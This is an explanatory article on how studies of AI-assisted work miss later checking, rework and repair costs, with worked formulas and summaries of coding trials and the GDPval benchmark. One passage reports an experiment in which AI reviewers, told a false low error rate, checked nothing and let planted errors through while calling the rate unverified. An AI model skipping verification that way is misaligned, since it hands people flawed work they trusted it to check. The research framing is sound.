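# Hidden rework and repair costs in AI-assisted work

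## What productivity studies measure and which costs come later

Workers now use generative AI to draft computer code, answers to customers, reports and legal documents. Most studies of whether this makes them more productive measure only how long the draft takes or how many pieces of work are finished. Hidden rework and repair costs are the hours spent afterwards checking, correcting, reviewing and maintaining the draft, or cleaning up after an error. People spent time on this work long before AI. The dispute is over whether using AI adds to these hours, and how much of the time it saves is left after them.

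Suppose a developer at an online shop has to add discount codes to the checkout page, which would take three hours by hand. The developer gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and tests code changes with little step-by-step direction. The agent produces a draft within minutes. The developer reads it, fixes a detail and submits it an hour after starting. A study that times tasks would stop timing here and record two hours saved.

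A colleague then spends ten minutes longer reviewing the change than a hand-written version would need, because it touches more files. A week after the shop starts using it, customers complain that the checkout applied codes twice. A support worker spends 15 minutes on refunds, and another developer spends 45 minutes finding and fixing the mistake. Four months later, a third developer, who is adding gift cards, finds the discount rule copied into three places and spends 30 minutes working out which copy matters. In this hypothetical case, the later work takes 100 minutes, compared with the 120 minutes saved.

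Gross time saved is the working time a task takes without AI minus the time it takes with AI, as measured in a study. In this example, it is 120 minutes. Net time saved is gross time saved minus all later time that AI use adds, whoever spends it, which leaves 20 minutes here. Only added time counts, because hand-written code also needs review and can break. The 45-minute correction therefore counts only if the developer would not have made the same mistake without AI. The added time can be negative if the agent catches an error that the developer would have missed. Full-lifecycle accounting means counting costs this way from the start of a task until its output is no longer used, changed or repaired.

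Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes much the same distinction between a "stopwatch view" and a "ledger view" of time saved, using a thought experiment about two analysts. Both receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. In the stopwatch view, the careless analyst saves 28 more minutes. Whoever later finds the two wrong figures will have to deal with the consequences, which depend on what the brief was for.

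### The path of a code change

Much of the evidence comes from software, because developers leave a dated record of nearly everything they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A developer saves a set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which anyone can later reverse. Commits collect on a branch, a line of work kept separate from the main program. When the work is done, the developer opens a pull request, which proposes adding the changes to the main program. A person or program reviews the changes and may ask for modifications. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the changes into the main branch. The team later packages the main branch as a release, a numbered version with a list of what is new.

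AI tools enter this path at different places. Autocomplete suggests lines while the developer types. Demirer and colleagues distinguish sync agents, which edit whole files while the developer watches, from async agents, which work on a task alone and submit a pull request. In most teams, a human still decides whether to merge it.

### Why the counts can rise without more useful output

The discount-code job produced one pull request, and its correction a week later produced a second. The mistake therefore doubled the team's output as measured by pull requests, and splitting the original change in two would have had the same effect. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) point out that commit counts miss code quality, as well as work such as review and design that changes no code. They recall that lines of code became a productivity measure because they were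 easy to count, although the measure encouraged padding. A count becomes a less reliable measure when managers make it a target. One manager interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) could not tie a surge in AI-written lines to money, and treated code volume as a warning sign instead.

Pull requests can also rise while other things go wrong. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft that didn't involve AI. In the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20%, and 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. The paper's preferred measure of speed is the calendar time from when a feature is first planned until customers have it, because a team can handle pull requests quickly and still wait weeks for a decision or an approval. The older DORA measures track how often a team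 deploys, along with the share of changes that fail and the time needed to restore service. Neither approach counts the working hours lost to a failure, but both at least show that something failed.

Support centres count cases closed per hour. A customer who gets a poor answer and comes back the next day adds two closed cases instead of one, and a customer who gives up adds one, the same as a customer whose problem was solved. For documents, the usual measure is the number finished or the minutes each one took. A report that takes ten minutes to produce and is twice as long as it should be looks like a gain for the writer, but neither measure includes the extra time its eight readers spend on it.

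Minutes per task can also mislead, because they fall when people check less, as with the careless analyst, and because AI can change which tasks people take on. In a technical note, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates two kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time the pre-AI set of tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same set takes with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have AI.

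Uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks can differ widely. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week. A bug fix takes two hours without AI and one and a half with it, while an internal dashboard takes five hours without AI and half an hour with it. Before AI, the engineer made 20 fixes and no dashboards each week. With AI, the engineer makes 20 fixes (30 hours) and 20 dashboards (10 hours). Uplift on old tasks is 40/30, or about 1.3, and uplift on new tasks is (40 + 100)/40, or 3.5. The larger figure counts each dashboard as five hours of labour, although nobody thought a dashboard was worth that much time before AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) applies this reasoning to published estimates of time savings. METR (2026) also analysed its own staff's sessions with a coding agent and notes that people with AI build nice-to-have tools they would otherwise skip. Epoch AI, another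 research group, treats estimates of time savings as an upper bound because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

### Four kinds of quality cost

Factories met the problem of costs that appear after production long before software teams did. Harrington, in *Measuring Money and Quality*, credits the engineer Armand Feigenbaum with the first system for reporting them, at General Electric's Schenectady works in 1943. Accounts of the early years differ a little. Austenfeld, in *The Cost of Quality*, traces a version with three categories to 1945, and in ASQ's *A. V. Feigenbaum* the American Society for Quality names Feigenbaum's book, first published in 1951, as the first text to set out the four categories still in use:

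- *Prevention costs* pay for stopping defects before they occur, for example through planning and training.
- *Appraisal costs* pay for finding out whether the work is good enough, through inspection, testing and audits.
- *Internal failure costs* come from defects that someone finds before the customer receives the product. Scrap and rework belong here.
- *External failure costs* come from defects that surface after delivery, such as repairs, complaints and returns.

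The split at delivery reflects an old rule of thumb, repeated by Austenfeld, that defects do less damage when caught earlier. Quality Magazine describes how practitioners extended the scheme to software and information technology.

Most of the costs of AI-assisted work can be classed as appraisal, internal failure or external failure. Appraisal includes a user's own checking, a colleague's review and an audit. An auditor checks a sample of finished work to learn how often it is wrong, whereas a reviewer decides whether to accept a particular piece. Rework means correcting or redoing work before it reaches the customer or user, so it is an internal failure cost. An error still present when the work is handed over for use is an escaped defect. Remediation means correcting that defect and dealing with its consequences, and is an external failure cost.

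The shop's correction of the double discount was remediation, but the same fix would have been rework if the developers had spotted the bug a day earlier, after the merge but before the release. It is easier to find the date of a fix in a repository than to tell whether a customer had already run into the bug.

The other awkward case is the gift-card developer. In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?*, Fowler imagines two applications that do the same thing equally well, one with tidy code and one with tangled code. Customers can't tell them apart, so neither has a defect in the factory sense, but anyone who later has to change the tangled code works more slowly. Programmers call the shortcuts that lead to such code technical debt. Krasner (2021), writing for an industry body on software quality, lists technical debt with delays, overtime and bug fixing as a hidden cost of poor software,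 separate from visible costs such as lawsuits and service outages.

### Who pays, and when

Whether a study misses time spent on rework or repair depends on who does the work and when. Timing the task captures what the user does during it. To capture the rest, a study must measure for longer or record other people's time.

| Cost | Quality category | Who usually pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions and tests, training staff | Prevention | The user or the employer | Before or during the task |
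| Checking the draft | Appraisal | The user | During the task |
| Correcting the draft | Internal failure | The user | During the task |
| Review | Appraisal | A colleague | Hours or days later |
| Rework after review | Internal failure | The user, sometimes the reviewer | Days later |
| Audit | Appraisal | The employer | Weeks or months later |
| Remediation | External failure | Colleagues, support staff, the customer | Days to years later |
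| Slower changes to untidy code | No clear fit | Later developers | Months to years later |

Costs to the customer are the easiest to overlook because they don't appear in the accounts of the company that caused them. Harrington argues that these indirect costs usually exceed the direct ones. ANSI's *ASQ TR2:2024, Cost of Quality for Better Performance* summarises current American guidance, which allows organisations to include costs to customers, end users and society in their accounts.

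Costs that appear later are also harder to trace. By the time the gift-card developer loses half an hour, nobody may remember that an agent wrote the discount rule. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports no known standard way to tag AI-generated lines in a repository. Without tags, researchers can see that maintenance has become slower but have trouble identifying which code slowed it.

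### How studies compare work with and without AI

A developer can do a job for the first time only once, so researchers can't observe that first attempt both with and without AI. Each study design works around this differently.

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a difference between the group averages, apart from random variation, is an effect of AI. Lijo stresses that when each task is done only once, such a trial gives the average effect but only loose bounds on the share of tasks that AI helped. A trial also captures later costs only if the researchers keep following the work, and Lijo recommends an audit of the finished products by people who do not know which ones involved AI. Trials have become harder to run. In an update on its own trial, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work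 without AI, which probably makes the measured gain too small. Developers in METR's earlier trial also worked on one issue at a time, while some people now run several agents at once.

A *difference-in-differences* study can estimate a tool's effect without random assignment. Say a support team closes 50 cases a day before it gets an AI tool and 60 afterwards, while a similar team without the tool goes from 50 to 54. The first team gained ten cases a day, but it would apparently have gained four of those without the tool, so the estimated effect is six. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without the tool, both teams' output would have changed by the same amount.

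A *matched event study* applies the same idea to many people who adopt a tool at different times. Demirer and colleagues pair each developer who adopts an AI tool with a similar one who does not, and track the gap between them each week from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. People tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the partner must also have opened a pull request on the matching date. The partner's figures come from exactly one year earlier, because today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. As a result, anything else that raised activity in the later year could be mistaken for an effect of AI. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on two coding tools without AI, where a large "effect" would have revealed a flaw in the method. The method works well for large numbers of people, but 30 weeks of follow-up is too short to capture repairs in the second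 year.

*Surveys* collect people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. They are cheap to run, cover jobs that leave no digital record, and can include direct questions about checking and correcting. But respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) cautions readers of its own survey about this, since developers in its earlier trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. Respondents also cannot report the time that people they don't know will later lose because of the work.

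### Three possible answers

One view is that most of the productivity gains remain after later rework is counted. Some trials graded the work as well as timing it, and if AI-assisted work is faster and at least as good, there are no obvious extra errors for someone else to fix. People also make mistakes when they work without AI, and AI can do some of the checking and repair. The weakness in this argument is the short follow-up, because a grade given on delivery is little evidence of how easily someone can change the code two years later.

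On a second view, later costs consume much of the gain. *Vibe Coding* distinguishes the volume of output from its value and describes extra throughput building up as maintenance debt. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* raises the possibility that individual developers look faster while creating review and maintenance work for others. This view holds only if AI-written work needs more repair than human work, and the extra repair time is large relative to the gross time saved.

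The third view is that the gains are real but delayed by steps that humans still perform. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) likens a company that buys AI licences without adding capacity to check the results to a factory that adds machines at the front of the line but no inspectors at the end, so the queue just moves. On this view, drafts sit waiting for review, and the saved hours don't go to repairs. Waiting isn't working time, so the net time saved can be large while the amount of finished work hardly changes. Adding a reviewer raises output straight away if review is the bottleneck, but if repairs are taking up the hours, the drafts have to get better or easier to check.

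## Calculating the time saved after checking, errors and repair

Two measurements go most of the way towards showing whether AI assistance pays on a given kind of task. One is how long the work takes, and the other is how often it still contains an error when someone hands it over. Lijo defines them like this:

- *Time saved* = 1 − (mean time with AI ÷ mean time without AI)
- *Excess escaped defects* = error rate of work handed over with AI − error rate of work handed over without AI

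Task time runs from when the user receives the task to when they hand over the result, so it includes their own checking. An error is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation.

The first formula divides one mean by another, which can give a different result from averaging the ratios for each job. If AI lengthens a 10-minute job to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute job to 60, averaging the two ratios makes AI look 5% slower, although the two jobs together take 75 minutes instead of 110.

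### A worked example

If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and the draft takes 26 minutes with it, the saving before checking is 34 minutes. If the user then spends 10 minutes checking the draft, the gross time saved is 24 minutes, or 40%.

Without AI, 2% of the finished work contains an escaped defect. With AI, 5% does, and each defect costs someone 300 minutes later. Over 100 tasks that makes three extra defects and 900 extra minutes, or nine minutes per task, which brings the saving down to 15. A colleague also spends five minutes longer reviewing each AI-assisted piece. That leaves 10 minutes:

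Net time saved = gross time saved − (excess escaped defects × cost of one defect) − other people's extra time

10 = 24 − (0.03 × 300) − 5

The 300 minutes is an average, so it can obscure rare errors that take much longer to repair. If 29 out of 30 errors take an hour each and the thirtieth takes 121 hours, the mean is still 300 minutes. A study that follows 100 AI-assisted tasks would find about five errors and would probably miss the 121-hour one. The formula also assumes the same average repair time for errors made with and without AI. If the AI-assisted ones take 400 minutes each and the others still take 300, the deduction rises from nine minutes to 14.

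### The break-even defect cost

Few organisations know how much work an error causes, so Lijo calculates how much an extra escaped defect would have to cause before AI stopped saving time. In the example, AI saves 24 minutes per task, so the break-even point is 24 ÷ 0.03 = 800 minutes of work per defect. Subtracting the colleague's five minutes from the saving lowers this to 19 ÷ 0.03, or about 633 minutes. A manager then only has to judge whether a typical error causes more or less than ten and a half hours of work. Lijo took the idea from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings.

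If AI makes the work faster and no worse, there is no trade-off between speed and quality to calculate. If AI had cut escaped defects in the example from 2% to 1%, the error term would have added three minutes to the saving rather than reducing it, and the net saving would have been 22 minutes instead of 10.

When AI makes work slower but more accurate, it saves time overall only if the repairs it prevents would take longer than the work it adds. If a tool adds six minutes to a task and cuts escaped defects from 5% to 2%, it saves time only when a defect takes more than 200 minutes to repair. Lijo cites a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. A break-even repair time can't be calculated from that trial because it measured a score rather than an error rate.

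Error rates are also hard to measure precisely. By the usual sample-size formula, a study needs nearly 600 audited tasks in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 2% one.

### Counting each minute once

Time spent on corrections should be deducted only if the measured task time leaves it out. If the user in the example spends four of the 10 checking minutes fixing mistakes, those four minutes are already included in the 36 that the task took with AI. Subtracting them again would wrongly reduce the gross saving from 24 minutes to 20.

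Lijo made this mistake in an earlier benchmark and has since withdrawn it. The old metric added the time for a full redo of every faulty draft, but the completion times already included that work. The result equals the true percentage of time saved minus the percentage of faulty drafts. With 30% of drafts faulty, a true saving of 40% would have come out as 10%.

The rule also applies to errors that the colleague catches during review. These add review and rework time, but they didn't get past review, so the 5% has to be measured on work that has already passed it. Published results need the same care. For example, the 19% slowdown METR found among experienced developers already includes the time they spent checking AI output.

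### Why better AI may not mean cleaner work

The example used a fixed 10 minutes of checking. To work out how long a user should check, Lijo uses a simple model from search theory, which goes back to work for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each further minute of checking therefore adds less to this chance than the minute before.

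If κ is five minutes in the worked example, ten minutes of checking catches 86% of the errors. Since 5% of the work still contains an error afterwards, about 37% of the drafts must have contained one at the start.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute later. If p is the chance that an error remains, the next minute has a probability of about p/5 of finding it. Finding it saves 300 minutes, so checking is worthwhile as long as p is above 1/60, or 1.7%. A user who follows this rule checks for about 15.5 minutes. The example ignores the time needed to fix an error the user finds. In Lijo's general formula, the threshold is κ/(c − R), where c is the cost of an escaped defect and R is the cost of repairing one before handover.

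The error rate at which checking stops does not depend on how many drafts were wrong initially. If the user switches to an AI system whose drafts are wrong a tenth as often, 3.7% of the time, checking stops after four minutes, but still at a remaining error rate of 1.7%. The switch saves 11.5 minutes per task, and just as many errors get through.

Finished work has fewer errors only when the system's own error rate drops below 1.7%. Checking is then no longer worth the time, though it takes a long run of clean audits to establish that the rate is that low. Above the threshold, making drafts easier to check, for example by attaching sources or tests, improves quality more than lowering the error rate does. If finding an error took 2.5 minutes instead of five, the threshold would halve.

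### Why over-trust looks fast

By this rule, the user who stops after 10 minutes behaves as if 12% of drafts were wrong, a third of the true rate. The table compares that user with one who knows the true rate and one who underestimates it tenfold. The AI system and the costs are the same in every row. The last column includes the colleague's five minutes.

| Share of drafts the user believes are wrong (true share: 37%) | Minutes spent checking | Minutes saved on the clock | Work with an escaped defect | Net minutes saved |
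|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 15.5 | 18.5 | 1.7% | 14.5 |
| 12% | 10 | 24 | 5% | 10 |
| 3.7% | 4 | 30 | 17% | −19 |

A manager who looked only at how long these users took would rank them in exactly the wrong order. Too much caution does less harm than too little. The better system's drafts are wrong 3.7% of the time, and a user who feared that 37% were wrong would lose about seven minutes per task by checking too long.

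Lijo's model rests on five assumptions:

- A draft has at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows the curve above.
- A repaired draft is sound.
- Users choose the checking time that minimises total minutes, including those that other people lose later.
- Users settle on that time in advance and don't stop at the first error.

Few users are likely to weigh other people's time as heavily as their own. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the finding that better AI leaves the error rate unchanged no longer held exactly. For any detection curve, though, the model still predicts that a user who trusts the AI too much never takes longer and never lets fewer errors through. The model is the work of one independent researcher, who has collected no data on people to test it.

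Lijo ran a small experiment on AI reviewers, all Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each checked a one-page brief with nine figures from company filings, and some briefs contained one planted mistake. Reviewers could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. They were told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, which makes a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

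In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer caught every planted mistake. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Under the experiment's assumptions, which counted each missed error as 600 minutes lost, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. It would have saved time overall only if each missed error took up less than about 95 minutes. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

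That fits the prediction about over-trust. But the reviewer didn't adjust its effort gradually, as the model predicts it would. In 96% of the reviews where the stated rate was true, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures. A full check caught every error, so the experiment could not really test whether a fixed share of errors survives sensible checking. It also used a single AI reviewer whose instructions stated the costs, which few human checkers are told.

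### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

Lijo also calculates the break-even cost for a well-known experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group had to recommend which of a company's brands to develop. Some of the consultants could use GPT-4, and the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

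Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A further group with GPT-4 also received training materials on how to use it. They took only 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. The break-even defect costs are therefore:

- GPT-4 alone: 6.8 minutes ÷ 0.139 ≈ 49 minutes
- GPT-4 with training materials: 11.5 minutes ÷ 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

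So AI saved time on this task only if someone could undo a wrong recommendation in about 48 minutes or less, which is not much longer than doing the whole task without AI. Such a quick repair seems unlikely once a client has acted on the advice. Graders who had not been given the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong, so the errors were probably hard to spot.

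The experiment had fewer than 400 people, so neither figure is accurate to the minute. It also covers a single task, chosen because GPT-4 would struggle with it. Other consultants in the study worked about 25% faster and produced better work on a set of product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. The wrong answers seem to come from trusting GPT-4 too much, but Lijo notes that the consultants may also have checked little because a mistake in an experiment has few consequences for them. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current system might well solve this case.

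### How review time limits the gains in GDPval

When OpenAI announced GDPval, its benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations, it claimed that AI could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that this figure counts only the time the AI system runs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the accompanying paper, also estimated how much faster experts would be using AI if they had to review its output.

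On 220 of the tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average, by their own estimates. Reviewing an AI deliverable took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for a draft, and graders rated its work better than the human expert's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues suppose that the expert reviews every draft and redoes the whole task in the other 61% of cases:

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

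That is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the figure rises to 1.39. Nobody timed the whole job with AI, so the total has to be added up from its parts, and including the redo does not count it twice.

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* uses the same logic to decide when to hand a task to AI. If a task takes an hour and checking the result takes half an hour, AI saves time only if it succeeds in more than half of attempts, even if drafting takes no time. For the GDPval tasks, the threshold is about 28%. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the experts down, even though it drafted faster than GPT-5.

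Lijo objects that a failed draft doesn't always need a full redo. If fixing it took no time, the task would take 113.5 minutes, and the speedup would be 3.56. The true speedup for this way of working is therefore between 1.12 and 3.56. It is probably above 1.12, since the experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time needed to review an expert's own work, which makes AI look worse.

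Other omissions favour AI. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. Nobody measured how many errors remained after review, so we can't calculate a break-even defect cost for GDPval.

Newer systems do much better. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 won or tied against the experts in 84.9% of comparisons. With GPT-5's drafting time, that gives a speedup of about 2.3. Part of the increase from 1.12 comes from counting ties as successes, and Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports the two rates separately. Claude Opus 4.1, the best system in the original paper, is a fairer comparison because its 47.6% rate also includes ties. The same formula gives it a speedup of about 1.24.

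If experts spend 109 minutes on review, even a perfect system would give a speedup of 3.56. With GPT-5.5, review takes up more than 60% of the remaining time, so further gains have to come mostly from faster checking. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, but the leaderboard's Elo scores only rate models relative to one another. They don't provide the success rate or review time needed for the calculation.

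### Minutes, wages and fees

A net saving in time can be a loss in money if the people who check and repair the work earn more than the user. Suppose the user in the worked example earns $40 an hour, while the colleague who reviews the work and the people who repair the errors earn $80. The 24 minutes the user saves are worth $16, but the 14 minutes the others lose cost $18.67, so the net saving of 10 minutes is a loss of $2.67. Anyone who knows the wages should also calculate the saving in money.

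Usage fees need their own column because converting them into minutes requires a wage, and wages differ between workplaces. By Patwardhan and colleagues' figures, GPT-5's fees hardly mattered, since a draft cost less than a dollar, compared with $86 for the review and $361 for an expert to do the whole task.

Fees can matter more for newer systems and shorter tasks. On a different set of benchmark tasks, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts the fee at between $1.42 and $6.24 per task, depending on the effort level the user selects. If everyone in the worked example earned $40 an hour, the 10 minutes would be worth $6.67, leaving 43 cents after the highest of those fees.

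## The user's own checking and correcting

The user in the worked example spent 10 minutes checking an AI draft, including four minutes fixing mistakes. Correction here means fixing AI output that is wrong or inadequate before handing the work over. Ordinary editing is the polishing that people also give their own drafts, so it counts as extra work only if AI drafts need more of it. Prompting means telling the system what to produce and giving it the background it needs. Correction and prompting overlap when a user fixes a draft by asking for another one. For example, a developer who tells a coding agent that its change broke the login page and waits for a second attempt is correcting an error, but an activity log would probably list this as prompting and waiting.

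Agarwal and colleagues classified comments from coding-agent users and found that 21% of these users described the effort of prompting and steering, while 18% described the effort of verifying output. For some, verifying took more time than the agent saved.

The time saving a study measures already reflects any correction done before the task counts as finished, but not correction done afterwards. If timing stops when the code passes a set of tests, it includes the time spent fixing failures but not the time needed to make the code readable.

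### Early trials and their finish lines

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelancers to write a simple web server and gave a random half of them GitHub Copilot, which began as an autocomplete tool for programmers. The clock started when a participant received a copy of the project and stopped at the first version that passed all 12 automatic tests. Participants who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%).

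Those 71 minutes included time spent fixing code that failed a test. Participants had little reason to fix anything else, since they could see the tests and their pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) counted the pull requests developers completed each week rather than timing their work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had each given Copilot to a random selection of their developers in 2022 and 2023. Across 4,867 developers, those who took up the tool completed 26% more pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the plausible range is roughly 6% to 46%. The weekly count captures correction indirectly, because time spent fixing Copilot's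 mistakes leaves less time to complete pull requests.

In the same data, developers ran 38% more builds, which turn source code into a working program and fail if the code is broken. Cui and colleagues suggest that some developers may have been accepting AI suggestions and then building the program to see whether anything broke. At Accenture, builds nearly doubled and their success rate fell by 17%. At Microsoft, the success rate barely changed, and several rough measures of code quality showed no sign of decline.

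*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google trial that used a more realistic task. In summer 2024, 96 of the company's engineers had to turn an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines into a working logging service. None of them knew the code. The researchers counted time in the editor and related tools until all tests passed. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, the researchers estimated a 21% reduction in time, with an interval from 40% faster to 3% slower.

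Engineers who coded for at least five hours a day seemed to gain more from AI, although the difference could be due to chance. The paper's tentative explanation is that the tools of the time required a lot of checking and editing, and that people who work with code all day do this faster.

All three studies had authors at companies that made the tools. A bigger limitation for measuring correction is that participants in the two timed trials knew they could stop once their code passed the tests. Developers at work often also have to satisfy a reviewer and keep working with the code afterwards.

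### METR's first trial

METR therefore ran a trial on real work, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

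Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The unadjusted averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure adjusts for that using the developers' own forecasts.

This study timed more of the work than the earlier ones did. Developers reported all the time they spent on a task, including changes they made after a colleague had reviewed the pull request, but not the colleague's time. Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screen recordings, available for some tasks, support the self-reported times. On those tasks, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports.

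The developers' estimates of how AI affected their time were much less accurate. They expected it to cut their time by 24% beforehand, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Becker and colleagues hand-labelled 143 hours of recordings to see how developers spent their time, and kept the 74 tasks with reliable footage. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it, and were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In the exit survey, three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw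 the result away and did the job by hand.

Correction can explain only part of the slowdown. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. Correction would take 9% of that time, or about 11 minutes, compared with a total slowdown of 19. The true share may be higher, because some time spent debugging AI code may have been counted separately, under testing and debugging. The time saved on writing and searching was less than the time spent on checking, prompting and waiting combined.

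### The second trial and the developers who stayed away

METR started a new trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
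|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably deterred others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

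Omitting a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

The timing also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so finished tasks were not always comparable. Some were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of these.

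METR nevertheless thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants, on the raw estimates, and on the view that AI would probably have helped the missing people and tasks most. Participants' enthusiasm in those conversations is weak evidence, because the first group badly misjudged its own speed. The argument about missing tasks is stronger, because it only requires developers to know which tasks suit AI best, and in the first trial they did. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as their forecasts became less optimistic.

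A reanalysis of the second trial's data by the blogger TFD shows a similar pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest estimate for an individual developer was 25%. The size of the speedup remains unknown, however, because no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

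### Output at equal coding time

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared each engineer's work across different weeks, for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it, with similar coding and browser time.

Coding time here means time in the code editor, so it includes most of the time engineers spent reading and fixing Copilot's suggestions. Pull requests per hour of coding still rose, so correction did not use up all the time Copilot saved. This is the best large-scale evidence that a gain can remain after users do their own checking.

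The weakness is that nobody assigned the busy Copilot weeks at random. Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Engineers might have split their work into smaller pieces, but the increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files.
- Deadlines might have pushed up a whole team's output, but an engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1–2% more pull requests from teammates.
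- Some weeks might just be more productive weeks for people who like AI, but use of Microsoft's AI tools in Word, Excel and Teams showed almost no relation to pull requests.

These checks can't rule out that some weeks bring work that suits Copilot. Such work would raise both Copilot use and the number of pull requests, even if Copilot saved less time than the comparison implies. The study also did not follow the code afterwards, so a later repair would count as extra output. All three authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

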